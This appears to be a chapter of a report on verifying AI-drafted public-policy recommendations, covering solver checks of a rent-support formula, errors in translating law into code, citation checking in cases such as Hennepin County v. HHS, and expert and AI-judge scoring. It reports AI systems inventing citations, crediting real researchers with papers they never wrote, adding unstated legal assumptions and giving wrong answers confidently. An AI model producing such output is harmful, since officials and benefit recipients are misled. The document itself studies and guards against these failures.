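A logic solver looks for the failure directly. As Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, explain, an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") determines whether any values can make a set of formulas true together. The analyst gives it the opposite of the requirement and asks for an income at which

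1000 ≤ y ≤ 1400 and 432 − 0.30(y − 1000) < 400 − 0.20(y − 1000)

Any income that the solver returns is a counterexample, a household in the poorest fifth that would lose money. It might return £1,350, where the award falls from £330 to £327. To find everyone affected, the analyst subtracts the present award from the proposed one:

change = 32 − 0.10(y − 1000)

The change is negative for every income above £1,320, so R2.1 fails. All households between £1,320 and £1,400 would lose money, and those at £1,400 would lose £8 a month.

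A taper of 0.28 repairs the plan. The change becomes 32 − 0.08(y − 1000), which falls to zero at exactly £1,400. The solver now reports that no counterexample exists, which is a proof for every income in the range, including those nobody tested. But the repair leaves no margin. If the poorest fifth actually ended at £1,410, a household with that income would lose 80p a month. The repaired plan also costs more, because awards fall more slowly and reach zero at about £2,543 instead of £2,440, so the team has to check R1, the budget limit, again.

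A spot check at £1,400 would have caught this error. Because both formulas are straight lines, testing the two ends of the range would have been enough. Real benefit schemes are rarely so simple. If an award depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about a household, there are more than a billion (2³⁰) possible combinations, and the one that fails may not look unusual. A solver can often rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one. Testing is still useful alongside a solver, and ISO/IEC's draft on AI systems notes that formal analysis can supply new test cases. For example, the ministry could keep £1,350 as a test for every later draft.

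Solvers can also identify the rule that a document breaks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) checked the reasons that Californian counties gave for decisions about CalFresh, the state's food-assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 translated the eligibility rules into logic and attached a citation to each. In one case, a county ended a person's benefits because their income of $2,678.41 exceeded the limit of $2,082, and the solver found this reasoning consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and cited the paragraph on income limits.

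The system distinguished consistent from contradictory explanations with 97.7% accuracy on 50 cases, each in its original and reversed form. But reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, while an AI-generated recommendation is more likely to contain a subtler error, such as applying last year's income limit. The system was also less reliable at citing the right provisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for citizenship rules but only 0.51 for income rules, which matter most in a scheme like rent support.

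### Errors in translating law into logic

A solver's proof applies only to the formulas it is given. If those formulas misstate the requirement, a reform can harm the people the requirement was meant to protect even though the proof is correct.

"Poorest fifth" is ambiguous because the UK government publishes poverty statistics both before and after housing costs, and the two measures put different households at the bottom. A household with an income of £1,500 and a rent of £700 has £800 left, while one with £1,300 and a rent of £350 has £950. Before housing costs, the poorest fifth ends at £1,400, so only the second household is in it. If the poorest fifth after housing costs ends at £850, only the first is in it. The repaired formula cuts the first household's award from £300 to £292, so the plan passes R2.1 if income is measured before housing costs and fails if it is measured after them.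 "Loses support" is also ambiguous. If a translator took it to mean losing the whole award, even the original plan would pass, because a household on £1,400 would still receive £312.

Language models increasingly do this translation, and their most visible errors are programs that do not run. *Closing the Loop* cites a test by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. In *Know Your Limits*, Claude was the best of the models tested at writing programs for the solver Z3, but about 25.5% of its programs contained errors. The same study found that models also added assumptions that the legal text did not contain. These are harder for a checker to notice than a crash because the program can still run.

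In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) measured how often a translation that runs also gives the right result. The Dutch government has a website where people can find out whether they need a permit, for example to put up a wind turbine, based on decision models that experts wrote by hand. Graus had GPT-5.1 write its own versions from the legal text, then ran both on 13,080 combinations of answers, covering 58 of the decision models. Although GPT-5.1 had been told which inputs and outputs to use, its versions matched the official ones on only 51 to 53% of combinations on average. For the decision models that answer yes or no, the figure was about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

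These results probably understate what AI systems can do now. Graus switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, gave it a single example to follow, and counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones. When he took the best of five attempts for each decision model, a third of the translations were perfect. But a ministry without an official version to compare against wouldn't know which attempt was best, and reading the code might not reveal it. For one model about wind turbine noise, GPT-5.1's version closely resembled the official one in structure but gave the same answer only 30% of the time.

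Complicated law is harder to translate. For the decision models that determine which kind of regulation applies, structural similarity to the official version fell from 0.56 for laws with short sentences to 0.22 for laws with long ones. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, reports four experiments with the eligibility rules for US food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Models did better with detailed prompts and simple policy logic, according to a summary by the Digital Government Hub, and web-based chatbots often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone.

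Most ministries have no official code to compare a translation with, so researchers have looked for other ways to find errors. Amrollahi and colleagues translate a rule into logic, translate the logic back into English, and then translate that English into logic again without looking at the original. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two versions were initially equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules. After a model identified which step had gone wrong and redid it, this rose to between 79% and 95%.

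The rules that repair did not fix often had exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", or thresholds that depended on something else, all of which are common in benefit law. Two equivalent translations can also both be wrong. If the first drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second translation will match the first. A separate language-comparison model flagged about 16% of the equivalent rules as having drifted from the original meaning, although that model also makes mistakes.

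Another method is to have several models translate the same law and look for cases on which they disagree. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, gave ten provisions of EU law to nine models from different companies. A solver found at least one case with different outcomes in about half of the 304 pairs of translations that overlapped enough to compare. Some disagreements came from plain errors. For instance, Kimi K2.5 treated two conditions in the EU's rules on unfair contract terms as both necessary when either was enough. But the method cannot find errors that all the models share. The study also gave each model only the text of one article, without the definitions and guidance that a lawyer would consult.

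Bae argues for a tougher test, comparing the program's results with records of real decisions. People usually grade such a program against answers from someone who has read the same law, so a program with the same misreading as that person can still score well. Bae's program for Korean companies agreed with 89.1% of 10,901 yearly disclosures. In a sample of the disagreements, most seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned the company, and not from misreading the law. Records show what people did, which is not always what the law required. A new policy has no records yet, but a ministry can at least test its program for the present scheme. If the program does not reproduce the roughly 30,000 awards that the rent-support scheme paid last month, the ministry should not trust it to predict who will lose under the new policy.

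Such a test requires keeping the answers away from the model. Bae discarded a first round of tests because the names of the answer files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model that had received no legal text named the correct revenue ceiling every time. After Bae isolated the model from the project files, it named the correct ceiling in 60% of the same cases.

### How well solver-backed checking works

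Amazon sells a service that uses language models and a solver to check statements against a policy document. The service translates the document into logic and has three language models translate each statement. It approves a statement only if the three translations agree and the solver proves that the statement follows from the policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them Amazon employees, reports that the service achieves 99.4% "soundness".

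The 99.4% is a vendor's figure and is easy to misread. An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − wrong approvals ÷ all decisions

The service made 1,689 decisions and approved 179 statements, 10 of them wrongly, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the statements it should have approved. A service that never approved anything would score 100% for soundness. Three language models voting without a solver approved 32.4% of the correct statements but made 30 wrong approvals. Amazon's researchers created many of the incorrect statements by mechanically altering correct ones, so real errors may be harder to catch.

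A low approval rate is tolerable if a person looks at everything the service does not approve. The service also distinguishes between reasons for doubt instead of returning only "cannot tell". If a statement's truth depends on facts that nobody has supplied, the service gives one example where it is true and one where it is false, so the checker knows which facts to ask for. If the three translations disagree, the wording probably needs a clearer definition. In a test of only 62 statements, several hours of human correction to the translated version of an airline's refund policy raised the share of correct statements approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none.

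### Ambiguity and open terms

Supporters of formal methods can reply that many of these disagreements were in the law before anyone translated it. A vague phrase in prose can satisfy everyone because each reader understands it differently, but a program has to give one result, so somebody has to choose an interpretation. An and colleagues found that the airline's promise of a refund for a delay of at least five hours did not make clear whether passengers who had travelled anyway could claim it. Similarly, translating R2 forces the ministry to decide whether to rank households before or after housing costs.

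Vernie and Grabmair found a more serious example in the EU's AI Act, which restricts systems that infer people's race from biometric data. They described a system that infers race from people's faces and is sold to police forces. Four of the models' translations prohibited it and four allowed it, because the models interpreted an exception that mentions law enforcement differently. Four read it as covering any police use, while the others required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagreed about the exception, so the split between the models was a good reason to have a lawyer review the text.

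This reply is persuasive only if someone compares translations or reads the definitions. A single translation makes the ambiguity harder to see than it was in the prose, because the code contains one reading and no sign that another was possible. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people encoded Australia's Copyright Act and reached different results unless they first agreed on key terms. A ministry should therefore define terms such as "poorest fifth" and "loses support" before anyone writes code.

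Some terms are vague on purpose. A law that requires a "reasonable" rent leaves room for circumstances its drafters could not foresee, and replacing the word with a fixed sum would change the law. In Germany, hospitals generally need a minimum number of cases a year to perform certain operations, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast of its cases if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still allowed to perform these operations rose from 34% to 64% within four years, as insurers applied the phrase differently. A program fitted to the early decisions would have been wrong about many of the later ones.

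When a rule contains a vague term, the practical solution is to encode the rest of the rule and leave that term to a named official. The program prompts the official to decide whether the rent is reasonable, for example, records the answer and the reason, and calculates the rest. If the official has not answered, the result is "cannot tell". When the vague term describes the recommendation itself, as in a requirement for clear reasoning, there may be nothing left to calculate, and the check depends on scores from experts or AI judges.

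## Checking the evidence behind a recommendation

A logic solver can prove that a formula leaves no poor household worse off, but establishing whether a text message persuades more tenants to apply for support takes evidence about tenants. R4 therefore requires every factual claim in the rent-support recommendation to have a real source that supports it. A checker can ask four questions about each claim: does the source exist, does it contain what the recommendation cites it for, does that evidence support the recommendation, and is contrary evidence missing?

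The checker should start from a list of the claims rather than the footnotes, because a claim with no footnote fails R4 too. One sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Reminders cost little and raise rural take-up by nine percentage points" contains two, and a good source for the effect may not cover the cost. A language model can draft the list, but an analyst who knows the scheme should add the recommendation's unstated assumptions.

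| Check | Question | Work for software | Work for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the source exist as cited? | Look up author, title, journal, date and identifier | Trace sources that no database lists |
| Content | Does it say what is claimed? | Find the passage and compare it with the claim | Read the passage in context |
| Support | Does that support the recommendation? | Redo the arithmetic | Judge whether the finding applies here (subject expert) |
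| Omission | Is contrary evidence missing? | Search for other studies | Judge which studies matter (subject expert) |

### Four checks on one claim

Suppose the AI system recommends sending text-message reminders to rural tenants, because reminders "raise take-up of housing support by nine percentage points". A footnote cites a 2023 article in a housing journal.

Most recent journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers register along with the article's details. A program can look up the code and check the citation's author, title, journal and year against those details. It needs to check all four, because an invented citation can include another article's real DOI. Here all four match, so the claim passes the existence check. If the program had found nothing, the result would have been "cannot tell", because databases leave out many council reports,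 older books and unpublished evaluations. The ministry can avoid most of these searches by requiring the team to keep a copy of every source it cites.

The claim fails the content check. The article describes a trial with 1,000 tenants in two cities, all of whom had started an application for housing support. Half received a reminder, and 59% of them finished the application, compared with 50% of the others. The nine-point difference is real, but it is in the share of applicants who finished a form, not the share of eligible households that received support, and none of the tenants lived in a rural area. A program that only searched the article for "nine percentage points" would have passed the claim.

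The team could correct the claim to "in two cities, reminders raised the share of tenants who finished their application by nine points". Judging whether the corrected claim supports the recommendation takes someone who knows how tenants apply. As first written, the claim implied that 720 of the 8,000 eligible rural households would gain support, which would lift rural take-up from 70% to 79%, well above the 73% that R5 requires. But reminders reach only people who have started an application. If 600 rural households start one each year, nine points means 54 more households, and take-up rises to about 70.7%, which does not meet R5.

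For the omission check, a librarian searches for other trials and finds two in rural districts. One, with 2,000 tenants, showed a gain of two points, and the other, with 3,000, showed none. Their average gain, weighted by size, is 0.8 points, or about five more households a year. The language model may have omitted these trials only because its search tool returned the city trial first. Reminders might still be worth sending, since they are cheap, but the ministry would need another way to reach the 2,400 eligible rural households that receive nothing.

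The team cannot prove that its search found every relevant study, but it can make a one-sided search less likely by deciding beforehand which kinds of study count, logging the search terms and databases, and running a second search worded against the recommendation, such as "reminders no effect". It can also ask an expert who had no part in the work which studies they would expect to see.

R4 covers only existence and content, so the corrected claim about the two cities would pass even if it left out both rural trials. The commissioner who set R4 should therefore add support and omission to it before the AI system produces anything.

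### *Hennepin County v. HHS*

In August 2026, a US court considered a policy with faults of all four kinds. Congress has funded local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy since 2010, and it provided $101 million for 2026. Up to a tenth of that could go on support such as training and evaluation. Congress reserved 75% of the rest for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" and 25% for developing and testing new ones. It separately provided $35 million for programmes that teach only abstinence.

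On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which awards the grants, invited applications on new terms, as Judge Christopher Cooper recounts in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. They could not "normalize" sexual activity among minors. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which still had two years to run. Hennepin County in Minnesota and King County in Washington State sued, together with a branch of Planned Parenthood and a sex-education organisation.

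HHS cited seven articles in its funding notices. Public Citizen (2026), the advocacy group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, argued that two were invented. For three more, the named author had never published in the named journal but had published an article with a similar title elsewhere. Those real articles did not support HHS's claims either. HHS cited one article on adolescents' decisions about sex, but the real article was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. It cited another to show that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the closest real article reviewed how well various fertility-tracking methods work as family planning. Public Citizen inferred that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices.

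These near-miss citations are harder to catch than fully invented ones. A hurried checker who searched for the author's name and a few words of the title would have found a real article and moved on. A checker who also compared the journal would have caught all three, and one who read the articles would have seen that the faults went beyond typing errors.

HHS did not defend the citations. Its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that Congress had neither required nor prohibited abstinence teaching in these programmes, and that the court should defer to the department's judgement. It added that the emergency timetable left no room for a full discussion. *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) pointed out that HHS had said nothing about the faulty sources.

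On 19 August Cooper issued a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the existing situation until a final ruling. He wrote that some of the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support HHS's statements, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. He quoted the figure of five faulty articles out of seven from a declaration by one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

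Some press accounts go further than Judge Cooper did. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) states that a judge found that HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist. Anyone who checked that claim against Crosscheck would find it confirmed, and would have to read the opinion to see that Cooper was more cautious. So when a recommendation cites a summary of a document, a content check should go back to the original.

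The citations also played a smaller part in the ruling than in the headlines. Cooper held that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the US legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably made or explained. He gave the citations a few lines of that discussion, alongside vague conditions and unexplained changes of policy, and gave much more space to lack of support and omissions.

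HHS had noted a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and the plaintiffs presented evidence that no existing pregnancy-prevention programme centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions. A programme that nobody has run cannot have been proven effective. Cooper thought the requirement seemed impossible to reconcile with the 75% share of the money, but he left that legal question for later. Even seven flawless articles on the benefits of body literacy would not have solved this problem, because Congress had asked for programmes that had been evaluated.

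The 25% share, by contrast, is meant for testing new ideas, so a lack of evidence did not rule out body literacy there. Cooper objected instead that HHS gave no reason for making every project test the same idea. The strength of evidence a recommendation needs therefore depends on the requirement it has to meet.

The plaintiffs presented evidence that teaching only abstinence generally fails to delay sex or reduce pregnancy. HHS had not addressed this evidence in its notices and did not dispute it in court. Cooper accepted it for the time being but left open whether abstinence teaching might suit particular age groups or communities.

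At the hearing, HHS's lawyer tried to soften the policy by suggesting that not all the teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper disregarded this because courts may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. An official who waits for a complaint before looking for better sources may therefore be too late.

The plaintiffs won only part of what they wanted. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues, but did not restore the cancelled grants. It was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, had the power to do so. He also warned that conclusions reached so early may change. According to Georgetown Law's (2026) list of filings, the plaintiffs asked him in September to order the money held.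 NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that on 25 September, less than a week before the end of the financial year, about $100 million was still unspent and a decision on the cancelled grants was still pending.

### Other false citations in government documents

HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) notes that suspected AI citations have appeared in US federal health policy before. In May 2025, a commission led by the health secretary published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist, and the Washington Post found at least 21 dead links among its 522 footnotes. South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in 2026 after at least six of its 67 sources turned out to be fictitious. In one report by ENISA,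 the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were faulty.

Checking that every footnote's source exists would have caught most of these faults, while a spot check could easily have missed them. A reviewer who opened ten of ENISA's 492 footnotes at random would have had a 42% chance of finding a faulty one, and would have had to open more than 50 for a 95% chance. A program can try all 492 links in minutes, so there is little reason to sample. Because web pages move, the checker should search for the title of any source with a dead link before concluding that someone made it up.

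Other errors come to light only when somebody reads the source. The MAHA report presented one study as evidence about children's sleep, but the study's author told NOTUS that the participants were college students. In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations, and its report contained an invented quotation from a real court judgment. Checking only that the judgment existed would have missed the error, but searching it for the quoted words would have caught it. Software can run that search for every quotation in a recommendation.

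The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. The Independent, a local news outlet, found at least four false citations in it, some of which credited real researchers with papers they had never written. A checker who looked up only the researchers would have found respectable people working in the right field, but looking up the papers or emailing the researchers would have exposed these errors.

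In the Australian case, Deloitte agreed to repay only the final instalment of its contract, which was worth about A$440,000, according to Australia's employment department. Accounts of the case often get the refund wrong.

In both countries, Deloitte corrected the citations and left its recommendations unchanged. This can be reasonable, because a false citation does not make a claim untrue and other evidence may be enough to support it. But Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who exposed the Australian errors, noticed that Deloitte had replaced some invented references with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims were not based on any particular source.

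When a claim has no supporting evidence, a ministry can delete it and check whether the recommendation still follows. If so, the claim can stay out; otherwise, the team has to go back to the evidence and write down what it finds, which may differ from the original claim. Asking a language model to "find a source for this sentence" skips that step and is likely to produce the study that agrees best with the sentence.

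### How well software can check sources

Software already helps find citations to sources that do not exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, reported on a scan of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 papers. Expert reviewers had missed all of them. Reviewers usually read for the argument and assume that the references are real, so a program that only looks up references can find invented ones they miss.

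Web search makes it easier for a model to avoid inventing sources, since it can copy the details of a page it has opened, but does much less to ensure that the page supports the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of individual statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows why checking a citation should involve more than confirming that the link works.

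Comparing a claim with a source is harder to automate than looking the source up. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research institute, tested this on the kind of document that governments use. They wrote claims about published policy research and asked AI systems how faithful each claim was to its source. The systems chose among six categories of truthfulness instead of just "true" or "false", so that the test could separate, for example, an unsupported assertion from a partly inaccurate one or from a reasonable inference. The systems chose the correct category between 48% and 54% of the time.

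That is well above the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six equally common categories. The score also counts some harmless mistakes, such as labelling a partly inaccurate claim "unsupported", since a person will look at the claim either way. A ministry would care more about how often a system accepts a claim that the source does not support, which a single accuracy figure cannot show. The RAND researchers tested baseline configurations and recommend trying newer reasoning models, so their figures are better read as a warning about untested tools than as a measure of the best systems available in late 2026.

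The researchers also tried to have AI systems write the test claims, but the systems struggled to produce complex ones, and people had to correct much of the output. A ministry that wants to test its own checker should therefore have analysts write at least some of the false claims, using mistakes they have seen in real policy papers. Each claim in the RAND test concerned a single report. The researchers suggest adding claims that draw on several documents, which would make the test more like the omission check.

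Even an imperfect checker can save a lot of reading. Wu and colleagues' automated checker agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. Suppose a recommendation contains 200 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and a checker is right 88% of the time about both kinds. It would flag about 39 claims, 18 of them correctly, and miss two or three unsupported ones. An analyst could read the passages behind the 39 flagged claims in a day, but should also read those behind any other claim on which the recommendation depends, in case the checker missed a problem.

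The checker should work from the text of the source, not from a model's recall of it. In a sensible procedure, the model copies out the passage it identifies as supporting the claim, an ordinary program confirms that those exact words appear in the source, and a person compares the passage with the claim. If the model cannot find a passage, the result is "cannot tell" until someone has read the source.

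### Why accurate citations are not enough

Suppose the ministry's AI system produces a draft with 30 footnotes, and every source is real and accurately described. Twenty-nine of them show that rural tenants are poor, live far from government offices and often fail to claim support. Only one concerns the proposed remedy, a new online form. The decision depends on that source, since nobody disputes the other 29 findings, so the draft is less well supported than it looks. A checker should mark the claims that the recommendation could not be justified without and spend most of the time on those.

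Several sources can also rest on the same evidence. If a think-tank report, a newspaper article and a parliamentary briefing all take a figure from a single survey of 300 tenants, the ministry has one piece of evidence, not three. A language model that draws on all three may present the figure as widely established. Tracing each figure to its original source takes time, but without this the ministry can't tell how much evidence there is.

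A recommendation can report a real study accurately even when the study is too weak to support it. Suppose take-up rose by six points in a district after it introduced an online form. If the district also hired advisers that year, or if take-up rose by five points in neighbouring districts without the form, the form may have done very little. A subject expert would ask about these other explanations, but software that compares the recommendation's sentences with the study's will confirm only that take-up rose by six points.

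Evidence also cannot settle what the ministry should value. A study might show that a steeper taper would save £2 million a year and cost some poor households £8 a month, but it cannot show that the saving is worth the loss. That is why the minister had to adopt R2.

Most of the evidence comes from other places and earlier years, but the recommendation is about what will happen to these tenants next year. Experts can judge how well the argument justifies applying that evidence to this case, though they will not always agree.

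## Scoring quality with experts and AI judges

Take-up, the measure of fairness that the ministry chose for R5, leaves out waiting times, travel, and whether tenants can understand the letter explaining their award. No program can settle whether a plan handles these matters well, so someone has to read and judge it. The ministry can make that judgement more reliable by agreeing on the questions in advance, hiding who wrote each plan, and having several people answer separately. An AI judge, a language model that scores or checks the output of an AI system, can then cover more drafts than people have time to read, provided the ministry knows how often the AI judge is wrong.

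### Writing a rubric

A rubric lists the qualities to score and describes what each score means. For the parts of R5 that take-up leaves out, the commissioner might adopt this one before any drafts arrive:

| Quality | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the evidence | Ignores the known reasons why rural tenants don't claim | Responds to some of them | Responds to all the main ones |
| Ease of access | Adds an obstacle, such as a longer journey | Leaves present obstacles in place | Removes an obstacle and adds none |
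| Actionable | Nobody could tell what to do | Clear action, but no responsible body or date | Names the action, the body and the date |

Without descriptions of what each score means, one rater's 2 would be another rater's 3. Each quality also needs its own score, because with a single mark for overall quality, a well-written plan could get a high mark even if nobody could carry it out.

The mistakes that models make are a good source of scoring criteria. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) began with expert-reviewed examples of policy briefs that language models had written from scientific papers. The models left out key findings, invented numbers and causal claims, wrote too technically for policymakers, and made vague recommendations. The rubric for a whole brief therefore covers depth, unsupported claims, tone and actionability.

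### Blind ratings and agreement between raters

Raters who know that a machine wrote a plan may mark it more harshly, or more generously if they are enthusiastic about AI. The ministry should therefore remove names and telltale formatting, mix the AI system's plans with plans that officials wrote for the same problem, and shuffle the order. The officials' plans also provide a baseline. If advisers find 60% of the AI system's plans actionable, that is a good result compared with 50% for the officials' plans, but a poor one compared with 90%.

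Each rater should work alone, because a discussion beforehand would hide how much they differ. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two advisers each call 90 of 100 plans actionable, and give the same answer on 86. Two people who each said yes at random 90% of the time would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of plans, so 86% is only slightly better than chance. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The advisers agree that most plans are actionable, but they hardly agree on which ones are not, and the ministry wants to find those plans.

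Even specialists with clear instructions can struggle to agree. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), pairs of researchers labelled 54 papers on tests of AI systems. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. Alpha was 0.73 on whether a test used realistic tasks but only 0.48 on whether it measured fairness, below the conventional minimum of 0.6. Scoring how fair a policy is should be harder, since these were yes-or-no questions about what a paper contained.

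When agreement is low, the raters should review the cases they scored differently. Often they have understood a word differently. For example, one rater might take "actionable" to mean that the ministry could act under its present powers, and another that it could act if Parliament passed a law. The commissioner can then reword the rubric, and the raters can try it on new plans.

### What experts made of AI recommendations

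*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) presents PubRec-Bench, the closest published test of this kind, built from 110 public reports. The reports cover care homes in the UK, foster care and adoption in the United States, and serious incidents involving children, from a collection held by the British charity NSPCC. Two people went through each report, extracting nearly 500 recommendations in all, each with the evidence that led to it. Language models then received only the evidence and wrote their own recommendations.

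In one American example, staff had to check 26 cases by hand because counties used a single payment code as a catch-all. The report recommended giving counties guidance so that the state could tell the different kinds of payment apart. A model would be given the problem with the code and have to propose a remedy.

Five experts with government policymaking experience scored 240 of the recommendations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a scale from 1 to 3, except for actionability, which they marked yes or no. The table shows the results when the model received no worked example.

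| | UK care homes | US foster care and adoption | NSPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.89 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| Relevance to the evidence | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Match with the human recommendation | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| Actionable | 60% | 58% | 60% |

The study tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3. Today's models would probably do better, but the results are still informative. Nearly every recommendation made sense and related to the evidence, yet the experts thought about four in ten could not be put into practice. An official who finds a draft sensible has checked its coherence, on which almost all recommendations score well, but not whether it can be put into practice.

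Edwards and colleagues suggest that the lower scores for matching the human recommendation may reflect a strength, because a model can offer a different perspective. The scores may also reflect missing information, because the people who wrote the original reports knew things that the extracts left out, such as which agency had the staff to act. Blind raters could help separate these explanations by choosing between the human and AI recommendations. In this study, raters saw both so they could score how well they matched, and the human version may have influenced their other scores. Edwards and colleagues also report no scores for the human recommendations, so there is no baseline for the 60%.

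A recommendation can be highly relevant and still assign a task to a committee that does not exist, so the high relevance scores do not justify the inference that the models invented little. Relevance scores cannot replace the source checks under R4.

Edwards and colleagues also tried to replace the experts with automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The three language models also served as judges by rating how well each AI recommendation matched the human one. No automatic score correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Two of the AI judges, Llama 3 and Command R+, correlated less with the experts' ratings than ROUGE and BERTScore did.

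Word overlap fails because recommendations with opposite meanings can share almost every word, as in "Open the Thursday office on Saturdays too" and "Close the Thursday office on Saturdays too." Wu and colleagues found that BERTScore stayed high when a brief lacked whole sections, and that ROUGE fell sharply after small grammatical changes that left the meaning intact.

### When experts disagree

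Agreement with experts is an attractive target because it can be measured and experts know things that models and generalists do not. But Edwards and colleagues report relatively low agreement among their own raters, without giving a figure. They also note that people who write policy recommendations can be biased and often produce poor ones. A model that matched the human recommendations perfectly would reproduce those faults.

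Expert judgements can diverge widely, as they do in homelessness services. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studied St. Louis, where caseworkers decide which households get intensive housing help and are supposed to be guided by vulnerability scores from official questionnaires. The paper measured how well the scores predicted these decisions by calculating the probability that a household that got help had ranked above one that did not, so 50% is no better than chance. The main official score reached 69% for single adults, but only 53% for families and 51% for young people. The housing available on the day explains part of this gap. Even so, a model that agreed closely with the official score would often disagree with the caseworkers, and it is not obvious which it should match.

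Some disagreements are about values. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 458 members of the public chose which of two homeless households should get longer-term housing. Some favoured the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured the one at lower risk, where the help seemed more likely to last. Both groups could have read the files perfectly, so more training would not resolve the disagreement. Averaging their answers would produce a policy that neither group supports.

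An adviser who disagrees with the majority can also be right about the facts. Suppose three advisers score a rent-support plan 3, 3 and 1 for ease of access. The average of 2.3 makes the plan look decent. But the adviser who gave it a 1 works in a remote district and knows that tenants there would have to show their documents at the nearest office, which opens one day a fortnight. An AI judge that learned to predict the majority would treat the 1 as an error.

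The ministry should keep every score and ask for a written reason for every 1. If the reason is a factual claim, the team can check it. If the rater read the rubric differently, the commissioner can reword it. If the raters differ in values, the minister should see both views, because the raters have no authority to choose between them. Agreement with experts is still a sensible target for questions such as whether a plan names a responsible body. When the question is whether a plan is fair, it is better to use expert scores to inform the minister's decision than to replace it.

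### Rankings that change from one run to the next

Pokharel and colleagues also asked whether language models could rank homeless households by need. For each group of households, a model compared about 40% of the possible pairs, which meant about 21,000 comparisons for the 325 single adults. An algorithm then turned the results into a ranking. The researchers repeated the process with the same model and files.

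The two rankings had little in common, with correlations ranging from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. DeepSeek's model did best on single adults and worst on young people. The answers that most influenced a ranking also changed between runs, and some counted in a household's favour in one run and against it in the next.

The researchers used two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, because they could not send confidential files to an outside company. Larger models, including GPT-4, gave consistent answers when asked ten times about the same pair, although that test covered only ten pairs. The result is therefore a concern for offices with the same privacy constraint, which may also have to run a small model on their own computers, but it does not show what a leading model would do in late 2026. If a recommendation includes a priority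 list, the team should produce the whole list at least twice, since consistent answers on a few pairs do not guarantee a consistent order.

### Benchmarks for policy work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Several now cover public policy, and they mostly test skills a model needs before it can write a good recommendation.

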